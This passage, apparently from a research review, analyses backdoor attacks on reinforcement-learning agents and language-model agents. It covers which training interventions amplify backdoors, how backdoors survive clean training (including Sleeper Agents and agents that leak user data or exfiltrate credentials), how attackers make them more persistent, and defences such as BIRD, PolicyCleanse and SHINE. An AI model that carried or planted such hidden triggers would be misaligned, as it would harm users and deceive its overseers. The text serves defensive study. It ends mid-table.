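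| Combination | Parts | Reason for testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Cheese | Weight decay, layer normalisation | Already published |
| Plastic | Layer normalisation, ReDo, SAM | Already published, in a different form |
| Lac | Weight clipping, layer normalisation | Joins the two methods judged to weaken backdoors most |
| SLac | Weight clipping, layer normalisation, SAM | Adds SAM to Lac |
| SSW | Weight clipping, spectral normalisation, SAM | Joins the methods that ranked best on weight size, effective rank and sharpness |

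The original Plastic combination, by Lee and colleagues, periodically reset the last layers of the network and used CReLU, an activation function that keeps both the positive and negative parts of each signal. Ma and colleagues left out CReLU and replaced the resets with ReDo.

In unpoisoned agents, the five combinations lowered the average score by 0.001 to 0.047. Using all seven interventions together lowered it by 0.094. Ma and colleagues did not attack agents that used all seven.

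### Protection that doesn't add up

Each cell gives attack success, then benign performance, for agents poisoned after training.

| Setting | Classic control | Physics control | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 / 1.000 | 0.234 / 1.000 | 0.178 / 0.745 |
| Weight clipping | 0.604 / 0.871 | 0.276 / 0.873 | 0.096 / 0.544 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.729 / 0.912 | 0.178 / 1.000 | 0.125 / 0.568 |
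| Swiss Cheese | 0.739 / 0.916 | 0.178 / 1.000 | 0.125 / 0.568 |
| Lac | 0.716 / 0.989 | 0.149 / 1.000 | 0.165 / 0.680 |
| SAM | 0.684 / 1.000 | 0.295 / 1.000 | 0.326 / 0.814 |
| Plastic | 0.715 / 0.942 | 0.229 / 1.000 | 0.368 / 0.724 |
| SLac | 0.740 / 0.932 | 0.207 / 1.000 | 0.417 / 0.816 |
| SSW | 0.694 / 0.994 | 0.237 / 0.953 | **0.418 / 0.915** |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the protective effects of interventions are not additive. They note that Swiss Cheese behaves almost exactly like layer normalisation alone, and that Lac protects less than either of the interventions it combines.

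In the physics and robot tasks, 15 of the 16 Swiss Cheese results (four attacks, two task groups and two stages) match those for layer normalisation to three decimal places, including the spreads. This is suspicious because weight decay did change the robot results when used alone. For example, it cut UNIDOOR's success after training from 0.264 to 0.090, so adding it to layer normalisation should have changed something. The table may repeat the layer normalisation figures. In classic control the two sets of figures differ, but neither setting had much effect on attack success there, so those results are weak evidence about whether the effects add.

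Lac, which combines clipping and layer normalisation, is a better test of whether the effects add. On robots, clipping alone lowered attack success by 8.2 percentage points and layer normalisation alone lowered it by 5.3. If these effects added, Lac would have reduced attack success to about 4%, but it was 16.5%. Most of the difference comes from two attacks, UNIDOOR and TrojDRL. UNIDOOR succeeded 3.4% of the time with clipping, 9.0% with layer normalisation and 17.7% with both. TrojDRL succeeded 46.4% of the time with both, more than with either alone or with no intervention.

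The robots also walked better with Lac than with either of its component interventions alone, which might explain UNIDOOR's recovery. UNIDOOR reduces its false reward when the agent's ordinary performance drops, so it can keep that reward larger under a combination that harms performance less.

In the physics tasks, Lac reduced attack success to 0.149, the lowest of any setting Ma and colleagues tested there, and the agents kept perfect benign performance. Their description of Lac as giving less protection than either of its parts is therefore true of the robot tasks but not of the experiment as a whole.

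Lac's results during initial training are less reliable. For TrojDRL and BadRL on robots, they are identical to the results for weight decay, which is not part of Lac. This looks like another copying error.

### Combinations that include SAM

On robots, Plastic, SLac and SSW raised average attack success to between 0.368 and 0.418, compared with 0.326 for SAM alone. The gains are concentrated in TrojDRL and UNIDOOR:

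| Attack on robots, after training | None | SAM | Plastic | SLac | SSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.344 | 0.778 | 0.882 | 0.862 | 0.916 |
| BadRL | 0.005 | 0.058 | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| SleeperNets | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.200 | 0.089 |
| UNIDOOR | 0.264 | 0.384 | 0.362 | 0.564 | 0.620 |

The largest change was on the Half Cheetah robot. Without interventions, TrojDRL never succeeded and cut benign performance to 0.340. With the three combinations of interventions, it succeeded between 79% and 95% of the time, and benign performance was 1.000.

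Ma and colleagues report that benign performance improves progressively from Plastic to SLac to SSW. Nearly all of the improvement comes from Hopper, where the averages over the four attacks are 0.23, 0.45 and 0.75. On the other two robots, all three combinations averaged at least 0.96. Plastic's overall score of 0.724 is slightly below the published baseline of 0.745. However, the breakdown by robot implies a baseline of 0.59, and Plastic is an improvement only if that figure is the correct one.

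The other task groups don't show the same amplification. In the physics tasks, attack success was 0.295 with SAM alone and 0.207 to 0.237 with the three combinations. In classic control, SLac was 0.004 above the baseline and the other two combinations were below it. With all 47 backdoor tasks weighted equally, average attack success is about 0.50 with no intervention, 0.52 with SAM alone, Plastic or SSW, and 0.54 with SLac.

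The combinations also did not make attacks on robots more successful during initial training, with success rates of 0.580 to 0.606, compared with 0.595 without intervention. Benign performance rose from 0.867 to between 0.913 and 0.951, which would make a backdoored robot harder to detect from its score.

### Does SAM interact with the other methods?

A combination that includes SAM can help the attacker more than SAM alone, even if its parts don't interact, because the other parts may also help the attacker. SLac is the only SAM combination for which the published results can show whether the parts interact, because Ma and colleagues also tested SAM alone and the rest of the combination (Lac) alone. If the two effects added, SLac's success rate on robots would be 0.178 + 0.148 − 0.013 = 0.313.

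| Task group, after training | Expected for SLac if effects add | Observed for SLac | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 0.664 | 0.740 | +0.076 |
| Physics control | 0.210 | 0.207 | −0.003 |
| Robots | 0.313 | 0.417 | +0.104 |

The robot results suggest an interaction between SAM and Lac. Lac slightly lowered attack success when used alone, but raised it by 0.091 when added to SAM. In classic control, the interaction only returned attack success to roughly its level without any intervention. The physics tasks showed no interaction, and the effect of SLac was almost exactly what would be expected from the separate effects of SAM and Lac.

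The robot result is uncertain because the reported spread in each of the four settings is larger than the 0.104 difference. It also comes from only nine backdoor tasks.

### A proposed explanation

Ma and colleagues offer a conceptual framework called Sweeper-Converter-Connector (SCC), which assigns a role to each of their three proposed mechanisms:

- The *Sweeper* clips or resets weights, freeing connections that the finished agent was using for its ordinary task.
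- The *Converter* normalises or regularises the network, so that the backdoor spreads over many connections and shares them with the ordinary task.
- The *Connector*, SAM, steers training to a flat region of the loss where the backdoor and the ordinary task can coexist.

Plastic, SLac and SSW each contain one method for every role. In this account, SAM reverses the effect of sharing connections by keeping the shared connections stable, so the backdoor should benefit from having many routes through the network instead of a few fragile ones.

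The physics results are hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. The interventions combined there filled the same three roles, yet attacks did worse than with SAM alone. The experiment also can't show whether all three roles matter, because no combination pairs SAM with only clipping or only normalisation. The extra success of SLac could therefore come from either part. The published weight maps and gradient comparisons cover only single interventions, so they don't show whether backdoors in the combined agents spread over more connections.

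UNIDOOR's adaptive reward offers a simpler explanation for part of the effect. If the combinations protect the robot's walking, UNIDOOR will keep its false rewards high. This attack accounts for about half of SLac's gain over SAM on robots and nearly two thirds of SSW's. The adaptive reward can't explain the rise in TrojDRL's success, because TrojDRL uses a fixed reward.

Even if the explanation is wrong, testing each intervention separately is not enough for a defender, because methods that weaken a backdoor on their own may strengthen it when combined with SAM.

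### Scoring a combination by how different its parts are

To explain why some combinations amplify backdoors more than others, Ma and colleagues propose a score called *Pathological Diagnosis* (PD). Each intervention $p$ has a vector $\mathbf{v}(p)$ of three numbers, its average ranks for weight size, effective rank and sharpness. The score of a combination $A$ is the sum of the distances between every pair of its parts:

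$$PD(A)=\sum_{i<j}\lVert \mathbf{v}(p_i)-\mathbf{v}(p_j)\rVert.$$

Swiss Cheese has only one pair. Weight decay's vector is (6.02, 3.15, 5.09) and layer normalisation's is (5.68, 3.23, 4.70), so

$$PD=\sqrt{0.34^2+(-0.08)^2+0.39^2}=\sqrt{0.274}\approx 0.52.$$

Measured by these ranks, the two methods leave a backdoored network in a similar condition. The SAM combinations score much higher, at 9.43 for Plastic, 17.42 for SLac and 18.64 for SSW. Ma and colleagues argue that interventions with very different effects interfere less with one another, and that developers could use the score to check a combination before deployment.

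The evidence for this is that the order of three combinations on robots matches the order of their scores, which would happen by chance one time in six. The match is even less informative because SLac and SSW differ in attack success by only 0.001, far less than the reported spreads of 0.146 and 0.092. Benign performance separates the three more clearly, but mainly because of Hopper.

The order doesn't hold elsewhere. In classic control, SSW had the lowest attack success of the three despite having the highest score, and in the physics tasks, SLac did worse than Plastic. The score can't account for these differences because each combination's score is an average over all the tasks.

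Adding up distances also makes the score grow with the number of interventions. A combination of two interventions has one pair and a combination of three has three, and adding an intervention can never lower the total. All seven together would score above 18.64, whether or not they helped an attacker, because they include every pair in SSW.

Dividing by the number of pairs removes that problem and gives average distances of 3.14 for Plastic, 5.81 for SLac and 6.21 for SSW. Lac has only one pair, and its distance must be at least 4.40 because the two interventions differ by that much in weight size alone. Lac's interventions are therefore further apart than Plastic's are on average, yet Lac slightly lowered attack success on robots and Plastic doubled it. Whether a combination includes SAM predicts the robot results better than the distance between its interventions does.

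Ma and colleagues also built SSW from the top-ranked method on each measurement, which tends to put its parts far apart. They then tested the score on the same experiment that suggested it. A fair test would choose new SAM combinations with equal numbers of parts and use the score to predict their order before running the attacks.

### What a developer can conclude

In their plain-language summary, Ma and colleagues warn that "unfortunate combinations of these tools can make the AI even more vulnerable". The warning applies most directly to a developer who trains a finished robot policy further with SAM and other interventions, using experience that an outsider could have altered. Leaving SAM out of this further training is a reasonable precaution.

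That precaution conflicts with advice for improving ordinary performance. Lee and colleagues recommend SAM with resets for pretrained networks whose design the developer can't change. In their test, a pretrained Atari agent scored 0.366 with neither method and 0.776 with both, although they froze the pretrained layers and trained only new final layers.

For agents trained from scratch, leaving out SAM may do little harm to performance. Lee and colleagues also tested their method without SAM or CReLU, keeping layer normalisation, resets and Shrink and Perturb. With eight updates per step of experience, this version scored 0.583, against 0.571 for the full method, and took half the computing time. With two updates per step, it scored 0.396, against 0.421 for the full method.

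A developer can't treat Swiss Cheese or Lac as a defence. Attacks on classic control tasks still succeeded more than 70% of the time with either one, and TrojDRL became more successful on robots. A low PD score doesn't show that an agent is safe. Leaving SAM out doesn't protect a released agent, because an attacker can add it.

The results may not apply to larger networks or to other versions of these combinations. For example, the original form of Plastic resets whole layers, which could remove part of a backdoor that ReDo would leave in place.

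## Whether a planted backdoor survives further clean training

Four papers on attacks include a short test of persistence, which the 2026 experiment did not test. In each, the researchers kept training a backdoored agent on clean experience. The backdoor still worked at the end of all four tests, although in some it had become weaker.

### Attack success during clean training

Liu and colleagues took an agent backdoored with SCAB, the attack that supplies a training opponent, and trained it further against normal opponents in the game Surround. They then counted how often the trigger set off the full sequence of four target actions.

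| Extra clean training steps | Attack success | Score without the trigger | Score when trigger moves take up 30% of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| 64,000 | 78.5% | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 102,400 | 69.7% | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| 128,000 | 69.5% | 9.4 | 3.1 |

Attack success fell by 14 percentage points during clean training and barely changed after the first 102,400 steps. The harm fell more, since heavy use of the trigger lowered the agent's score by 92% before clean training and by 67% after it.

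Liu and colleagues expected clean training to have little effect because they likened it to an attack with fewer triggers. In Pong, their attack worked about as well when the opponent started the trigger 1% of the time (33.4%) as when it did so 3% of the time (34.4%). The comparison is weak because the agent still receives rewards for the target actions when triggers are rare, while clean training removes those rewards completely. The test was also short. Kiourti and colleagues trained their Atari agents on 80 million states, over 600 times as many as in the test's longest run.

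In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues trained for much longer, adding 1 million steps in Acrobot and 5 million in Pendulum. Their networks had 64 units per layer, like those in the 2026 experiment. Ordinary fine-tuning, which kept the original training settings, gradually reduced attack success but never eliminated it, and barely changed benign performance.

They also tried *super-fine-tuning*, which keeps changing the learning rate and works better than ordinary fine-tuning against backdoors in other kinds of deep learning. Here it reduced attack success faster than ordinary fine-tuning, but by less overall. The backdoor remained, and the agents' benign performance dropped sharply and did not recover.

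### Tests that measured wins and returns

The other two tests measured how well the agent performed with the trigger present, which is a less direct sign of whether the backdoor survived.

Wang and colleagues recorded 1,000 normal games and trained their BACKDOORL agents on them for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They then ran 1,000 games per contest with the trigger.

| Contest | Wins without the trigger, before clean training | Wins with the trigger, before | Wins with the trigger, after |
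|---|---|---|---|
| Race between four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Race between humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Blocking a runner | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

The four-legged robots regained more than half of the wins they had lost because of the trigger, and the sumo wrestlers regained about two thirds. The humanoid racers did even worse than before, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Another 500 epochs changed the win rates by no more than about one percentage point. The agents had needed only about 150 epochs to learn the backdoor.

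A higher win rate after clean training may mean that the agent got better at the game rather than that it forgot the backdoor. Comparing win rates without the trigger before and after clean training would help to distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report only the rates before clean training.

Gong and colleagues found even less change in agents trained on datasets poisoned with BAFFLE. They trained the agents further on the clean records that the poisoned ones had replaced, for a tenth as long as the original training.

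Before this clean training, showing the agent the trigger at every twentieth step cut average returns by 17% to 39%, depending on the task. Afterwards, returns with the trigger rose by 3.4% in Hopper, 8.1% in Half Cheetah and 1.2% in the driving task, and fell by 0.9% in Walker2D, a two-legged robot. Even the largest gain, in Half Cheetah, recovered only about a quarter of the return lost to the trigger.

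### Why clean training forgets slowly

Wang and colleagues suspect that clean training improves the agent's normal behaviour without erasing the losing behaviour, because the trigger rarely appears in normal games. The mathematics of gradient descent supports this.

In the earlier lander example, the score $d$ for the target action over the alternative is −2 on an ordinary flight. A trigger neuron with an outgoing weight $w=4$ adds $wh$ to this score, where its output $h$ is 1 when the trigger appears and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the loss for that weight is

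$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial d}\,h.$$

On every clean state $h=0$, so the gradient is exactly zero. A million clean flights would leave the weight at 4.

The backdoor can still weaken because the other weights change. Suppose clean training makes the lander favor the alternative action more strongly, moving its score without the trigger from −2 to −3. With the trigger, the score then falls from 2 to 1, and the probability of the target action drops from 88% to 73%. Attack success falls by 15 points even though the trigger's own weight hasn't changed. A partial decline like the one in Surround could happen this way.

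Removing the backdoor doesn't increase the reward in clean training either. For InfrectroRL, Vyas and colleagues prove that deleting the backdoor's neurons would not change the expected return on clean inputs.

Most backdoors are probably less isolated than the one in this example. Some triggers are values that the sensors can also show in normal operation, including all those that Ma and colleagues designed for Acrobot and Pendulum in *UNIDOOR*. One Acrobot trigger sets the cosine of the upper arm's angle to 1, its true value whenever the arm hangs straight down. Clean training on such states can directly change how the agent responds to that value, which may partly explain why attack success fell in their test.

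The effect of clean training also depends on the type of neuron. A ReLU neuron that is switched off passes no gradient back to its incoming weights, so clean training can't change how it detects the trigger. A tanh neuron with an output of zero does pass the gradient back, multiplied by its outgoing weight of 4, so clean training will change any incoming weights from sensors that are active on ordinary flights. Ma and colleagues used tanh neurons, so backdoors in their small control networks may be easier to disturb than the ReLU version of the example suggests.

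### What weight decay or a reset might do

A plasticity intervention can change a weight that receives no gradient. The figures below are inferences from the lander example, not experimental results. They assume that clean training keeps the ordinary weights where they are and that weight decay uses the 2026 experiment's penalty of 0.00001 with a learning rate of 0.0003.

| Method during clean training | Effect on the trigger's weight of 4 | Target action with the trigger |
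|---|---|---|
| None | Stays at 4 | 88% |
| Weight decay with plain gradient descent | Falls to 2 after about 230 million updates | 50% by then |
| Weight decay as part of Adam's gradient | Falls to 2 after about 6,700 updates | 50% by then |
| ReDo | Falls to 0 at the next reset | 12% |

Adam acts so much faster because it enlarges the tiny penalty to a full step when a weight receives no other gradient. The estimate assumes the optimiser starts fresh. If it kept its running averages from the poisoned training, the decline would begin more slowly.

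During clean training, ReDo would reset the trigger neuron because it is inactive on every clean state. The agent would also see no triggered states from which to relearn what an intervention removes. An intervention that barely weakened backdoors in the 2026 experiment could therefore work much better once the poisoning has stopped.

The backdoor could instead survive if it shares its neurons with the ordinary task. ReDo would classify those neurons as active and not reset them, and clean training would restore the shared weights whenever weight decay reduced them.

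### Backdoors in language-model agents

Researchers have studied persistence in more detail in language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write security flaws into code when a trigger appeared. According to Zhan and colleagues, the behaviour survived PPO safety training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one setting it became slightly more common, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

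In later experiments, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained tool-using agents to leak a user's data when certain text appeared, then fine-tuned them on clean examples. In customer-service tasks, attack success stayed above 90% after thousands of these examples. In web-browsing tasks, it stayed at 100% after fine-tuning on a clean version of the dataset they had poisoned.

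They also trained a backdoored customer-service agent with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. After three passes, the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task, and the trigger never appeared, so the training never penalised the leak.

Zhan and colleagues found much more forgetting. They planted a backdoor in three models that fix software problems. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the models tried to send passwords and other credentials to an outside server. They then trained the models with 3,000 updates of *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate recorded examples, followed by reinforcement learning on other software tasks.

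| Model size (weights) | Attack success after planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so one percentage point is one case. In a second test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's rate from 6% to 12%.

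These results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves backdoors better than supervised fine-tuning, because the reinforcement learning hardly changed the weights. Its learning rate was at most a hundredth of the fine-tuning rate, and it made far fewer updates. An Adam-type optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate in each update, so the fine-tuning could have moved a weight by up to about 0.15, and the reinforcement learning by only about 0.0003.

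More clean training helped, but how much seemed to depend on the data. Another 3,100 updates on the same examples lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 20% to 17%, and 800 more left it at 16%. When Zhan and colleagues switched to examples the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. This doesn't prove that the new data caused the larger drop, because that run was longer than the 800-update one and used failed attempts at tasks instead of successful ones.

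The results also varied with the choice of training data. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the datasets for different stages partly overlapped, 40% of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model still worked after clean fine-tuning. On the 3-billion-parameter model, 49% still worked, compared with 8% in the table.

Zhan and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the forgetting. Before clean fine-tuning, the gradient for ordinary tasks pointed against the backdoor in all three models, so the first clean updates should have weakened it. The researchers then compared versions of the backdoor for which this gradient was close to neutral. These versions differed in strength, meaning how much probability the model gives to the target behaviour. Two backdoors can differ in strength even if both have a 100% success rate. After clean fine-tuning, the weakest versions worked 23% of the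 time, and the strongest up to 95%.

An attacker can also deliberately make a backdoor more persistent. Zhan and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

A backdoor can be planted even earlier, during pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text, using two poison designs. One produced a backdoor that survived supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred answers and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. The other produced a much weaker backdoor from the start.

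### A robot controlled by a large model

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tests a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. This kind of model falls between the language models and the small control policies. The trigger is an object in the scene that redirects a simulated robot arm.

Attack success fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, and to 73.4% after 5,000. The robot's success rate on normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 94.6% and then 90.2%. The ratio of attack success to normal success went from 91% to 82% and then 81%. The drop in attack success between 1,000 and 5,000 steps may therefore be due more to the robot getting worse at tasks in general than to the backdoor weakening.

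The paper attributes the backdoor's survival partly to the weights it shares with normal behaviour, but the experiment does not compare shared and separate weights.

### Amount of training, trigger and network size

| Case | Network | Trigger | Clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAB | Image network with an LSTM | Opponent does nothing for four steps | 128,000 steps | 69.5% success, down from 83.2% |
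| UNIDOOR | 64 units per layer | False sensor value | 1 million or 5 million steps | Lower success, but above zero |
| BACKDOORL | Two-layer LSTM | Opponent stands still | 700 epochs on 1,000 games | Fewer wins with the trigger in all four contests |
| BAFFLE | Policies from nine algorithms | Three sensor values or an image patch | A tenth of the original training | Nearly all of the harm in three of four tasks |
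| Robot arm | Vision-language-action model | Object in the scene | 5,000 steps | 73.4% success, down from 86.4% |
| Customer-service and web agents | Language models | Text in a tool's output or web page | Thousands of examples | More than 90% success |
| Software agents | Language models with 3–30 billion weights | Comment in code | 3,000 updates, then reinforcement learning | 7–20% success, down from 100% |

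The amounts of further training are hard to compare because studies measure them in steps, epochs or updates. Only Gong and colleagues give the length as a share of the original training. New data may matter more than the number of updates, since progress stalled both when Wang and colleagues kept reusing the same 1,000 games and when Zhan and colleagues kept reusing the same examples.

The kind of trigger doesn't clearly predict persistence either. BAFFLE's robot backdoors hardly weakened, even though their triggers set three velocity readings to their median values in the data. If clean training can change the response to a value that occurs naturally, these triggers should have been among the easiest to forget. The backdoors may have persisted because the three medians rarely occur together, so clean training seldom includes the full trigger.

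Network size doesn't explain the differences between the language models. The 7-billion-parameter model kept more of its backdoor than either the smaller or the larger one, and Boisvert and colleagues saw far less forgetting in models of similar size. The share of poisoned data doesn't explain that last difference either, since triggered examples made up about half of the data used to plant the backdoor in both the software agents and the customer-service agents.

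None of these experiments compares clean training with and without a plasticity intervention on an agent that already has a backdoor. The language models contain normalisation layers, but the researchers did not remove them for comparison. The effect of these interventions on backdoor persistence in reinforcement learning agents is therefore unknown.

### What language models can show about small control policies

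The explanation for slow forgetting should apply to both language models and reinforcement learning agents, because gradient descent does not directly correct a network's response to a trigger that never appears in training. The language-model results also show that good performance on ordinary tasks after further training is not evidence that a backdoor is gone.

The rates of forgetting are unlikely to carry over from small networks to large ones. The Lunar Lander policy in the 2026 experiment has about 5,000 weights, and the middle-sized software agent has over a million times as many. A small network has to use most of its weights for the ordinary task, so clean training may disturb a backdoor more often than it would in a large network.

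Differences in training could have the opposite effect. The software agents were still learning their job during clean fine-tuning, so their weights had to change. A trained lander that keeps practising the same landing has little left to learn, so its gradients may be small and its backdoor may last longer. Without tests that vary network size and task separately, we can't use the 7–20% that remained in the software agents to estimate how much would remain in a robot's control policy.

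## Removing a backdoor by resets, retraining or flat-minimum fine-tuning

Clean training often leaves a backdoor in place because the trigger never appears. A defender who suspects a backdoor can search for the trigger and train the agent to ignore it, reset the neurons that respond to it, or fine-tune the agent with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Each approach has sharply reduced attack success in some experiments, but researchers have tested SAM against backdoors only in image classifiers. Many backdoors that seemed to be gone from image classifiers came back after brief training on poisoned data.

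### Resetting the neurons that respond to the trigger

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing whether a plasticity intervention can remove a backdoor from a trained agent. The defender has the trained policy, its value network and a clean copy of the environment, but doesn't know the trigger and lacks the resources to train a new agent from scratch.

BIRD first tries to recover the trigger. An attacker's false rewards can teach the value network to expect a high return when the trigger appears, so BIRD searches for a change $\Delta$ to the agent's observations that raises this expectation:

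$$\max_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_s\left[Q\big(s+\Delta,\ \pi(s+\Delta)\big)\right]-\lambda R(\Delta).$$

The penalty $R$ favours small, compact patterns, since most image triggers are patches. BIRD then runs the agent with the recovered pattern in its observations. If the genuine reward falls sharply, BIRD classifies the agent as backdoored.

To remove the backdoor, BIRD finds the 10 to 30 neurons that are most active when the pattern is present and resets them to zero. It then retrains the whole policy with PPO, showing the pattern in some states and giving only genuine rewards. It also limits how much the policy may change in clean states, which protects ordinary performance.

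| Task | Normal result | With the trigger | With the trigger, after clean fine-tuning | With the trigger, after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 11 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 21 | 543 |
| Q\*bert | 13,488 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 |
| Cooperative team game (COMA) | 93.0% wins | 1.3% | 5.3% | 90.7% |
| Blocking a runner | 52.8% wins | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% |
| Race between four-legged robots | 49.7% wins | 22.5% | 21.5% | 43.1% |

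BIRD restored most of the lost performance in every task, while clean fine-tuning restored almost none. But the four-legged robots had regained more than half of their lost wins when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them on normal games. The benefit of clean fine-tuning therefore seems to depend heavily on how it is done.

The reset was essential. When Chen and colleagues retrained agents on the recovered pattern without resetting any neurons, the cooperative team won only 6.7% of games with the real trigger, and the robot blocking a runner won 29.5%. The recovered pattern usually differs from the real trigger, so an agent can learn to ignore the pattern and still respond to the trigger. Both activate many of the same neurons, so resetting those neurons also weakens the response to the real trigger.

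This result may not carry over to ReDo. ReDo resets neurons that activate weakly on the states the agent visits, while BIRD resets neurons that activate strongly when the recovered trigger is present. Both would reset a neuron that responded only to the trigger. If the neuron also helped with the ordinary task, BIRD could still reset it but ReDo would not.

The resets may also differ. ReDo leaves a neuron able to learn again, but if BIRD sets all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to zero, the neuron receives no gradient and stays inactive, which amounts to deleting it. Chen and colleagues did not test BIRD's reset without the retraining that follows, so its effect alone is unknown.

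The BIRD paper tests an attacker who anticipates the reset and penalises large weights while planting the backdoor, so that no neuron becomes unusually active. In Space Invaders, BIRD still raised the agent's score with the trigger present from 170 to 512, compared with a normal score of 582.

A SleeperNets trigger might be harder for BIRD to find. In the earlier lander example, the trigger lowers a state's value from 10 to 1, so a search for patterns that raise the value would move away from it. BIRD also needs the right value network, and an attacker who republishes an agent could leave that network out or supply a clean one.

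### Retraining with the trigger present

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes backdoors that an opponent's moves activate, as in BACKDOORL. The defender can run the suspect agent in its environment and see its rewards, but has no value network.

PolicyCleanse trains an opponent to make the suspect agent do badly. The opponent moves for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against a four-legged robot, then stands still for 50 steps. If the suspect falls over or its reward collapses while the opponent stands still, the opponent's moves have probably activated a backdoor. The search can fail from any one starting position, so PolicyCleanse repeats it from several. It correctly classified all the agents Guo and colleagues tested, 50 backdoored and 50 clean for each contest and type of robot.

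To remove the backdoor, PolicyCleanse takes recordings of the agent failing and replaces its actions with ones that would have earned more reward. It then trains the agent to imitate a mix of these corrected recordings and normal games. Win rates were at least 3% higher than after Wang and colleagues' clean fine-tuning.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) later reported a modest benefit from PolicyCleanse. With the trigger, a backdoored humanoid racer won 34.7% of races before treatment and 39.7% after. The treated agent still won less often than a clean agent (47.0%), so detecting a backdoor does not guarantee that it can be removed.

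Both BIRD and PolicyCleanse need an environment where the defender can experiment safely. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, instead assume that the agent is already at work somewhere the attacker can place triggers. SHINE learns from the agent's failures:

1. It fits a model that predicts the outcome of each run and identifies the time steps that contributed most to failure.
2. At those steps, it hides as much of the agent's observation as it can without changing the action. What remains visible is probably the trigger.
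3. It retrains the agent in the same environment with genuine rewards, limiting how far the policy may change in states that appear to be clean.

Yuan and colleagues compared SHINE with ordinary retraining in the same environment:

| Task | Before the defence | Ordinary retraining | SHINE | Backdoored agent without triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.010 | 0.032 | 0.728 | 0.680 |
| Space Invaders | 108 | 639 | 833 | 685 |
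| Blocking a runner | 17.9% wins | 27.8% | 48.2% | 49.8% |
| Race between four-legged robots | 16.2% wins | 37.6% | 52.4% | 52.0% |

Ordinary retraining helped considerably in Space Invaders, where clean fine-tuning had achieved nothing in the BIRD experiment. The attacks differed, but this result would be expected because triggers still appear in SHINE's environment and the agent receives the genuine reward for its response. Taking the target action now lowers its reward, so training discourages that response.

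SHINE comes with a guarantee. If $\eta$ is the agent's expected return in a clean environment, $\pi$ the old policy and $\hat\pi$ the retrained one, then

$$|\eta(\pi)-\eta(\hat\pi)|\le C\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed in a state, and $C$ is a constant. If these probabilities change little in every clean state, ordinary performance can't change much. However, the algorithm limits the average change over states it classifies as clean, not the largest change over all clean states.

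A second part of the guarantee is that the agent's return in the poisoned environment should not fall if each update optimises a theoretical lower bound exactly. This is much weaker than guaranteeing that the backdoor will be removed. For example, a Pong agent whose score rose from −0.010 to zero would satisfy this part of the guarantee.

SHINE also needs failed runs, although as few as 20 can be enough. That many failures are acceptable in a video game, but 20 crashes would be hard to accept with a drone. Chen, Chin and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published Atari performance, even with the official code and help from its first author.

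In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had more success with SHINE, but found that both SHINE and BIRD were less effective against newer attacks. They measured the share of lost performance that each defence restored, where a score above 1 means the agent performed better than before the attack. Against standard attacks, BIRD scored 0.88 and SHINE 1.07. When the attacker kept all rewards within the environment's natural range, BIRD's score fell to 0.64 and SHINE's to 0.72. Yu and colleagues have an interest in promoting their own rival defence, but the drop is consistent with BIRD's reliance on unusually high value estimates.

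### Pruning and last-layer resets in image classifiers

Image classifiers provide more direct tests of resets on clean data, because defenders there often don't try to recover the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, a selection method similar to ReDo's, and then fine-tunes the network. It completely disabled most backdoors that aimed for a specific wrong answer. For an attack on traffic-sign recognition in which any wrong answer counted as success, it cut the success rate from 99% to 29%.

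Later attacks were harder to remove. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-pruning reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 95.7% to 21.7%, but two attacks still succeeded 79% and 68% of the time. If a backdoor uses neurons that are also active on clean images, pruning the least active neurons will miss it.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tested what happens when a defender reinitialises only the last layer and then trains the whole network on clean images. They compared this with their own method, feature shift tuning, and with a simplified form of fine-tuning with SAM. The figures are average attack success rates on three sets of images:

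| Treatment | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | GTSRB (traffic signs) | Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
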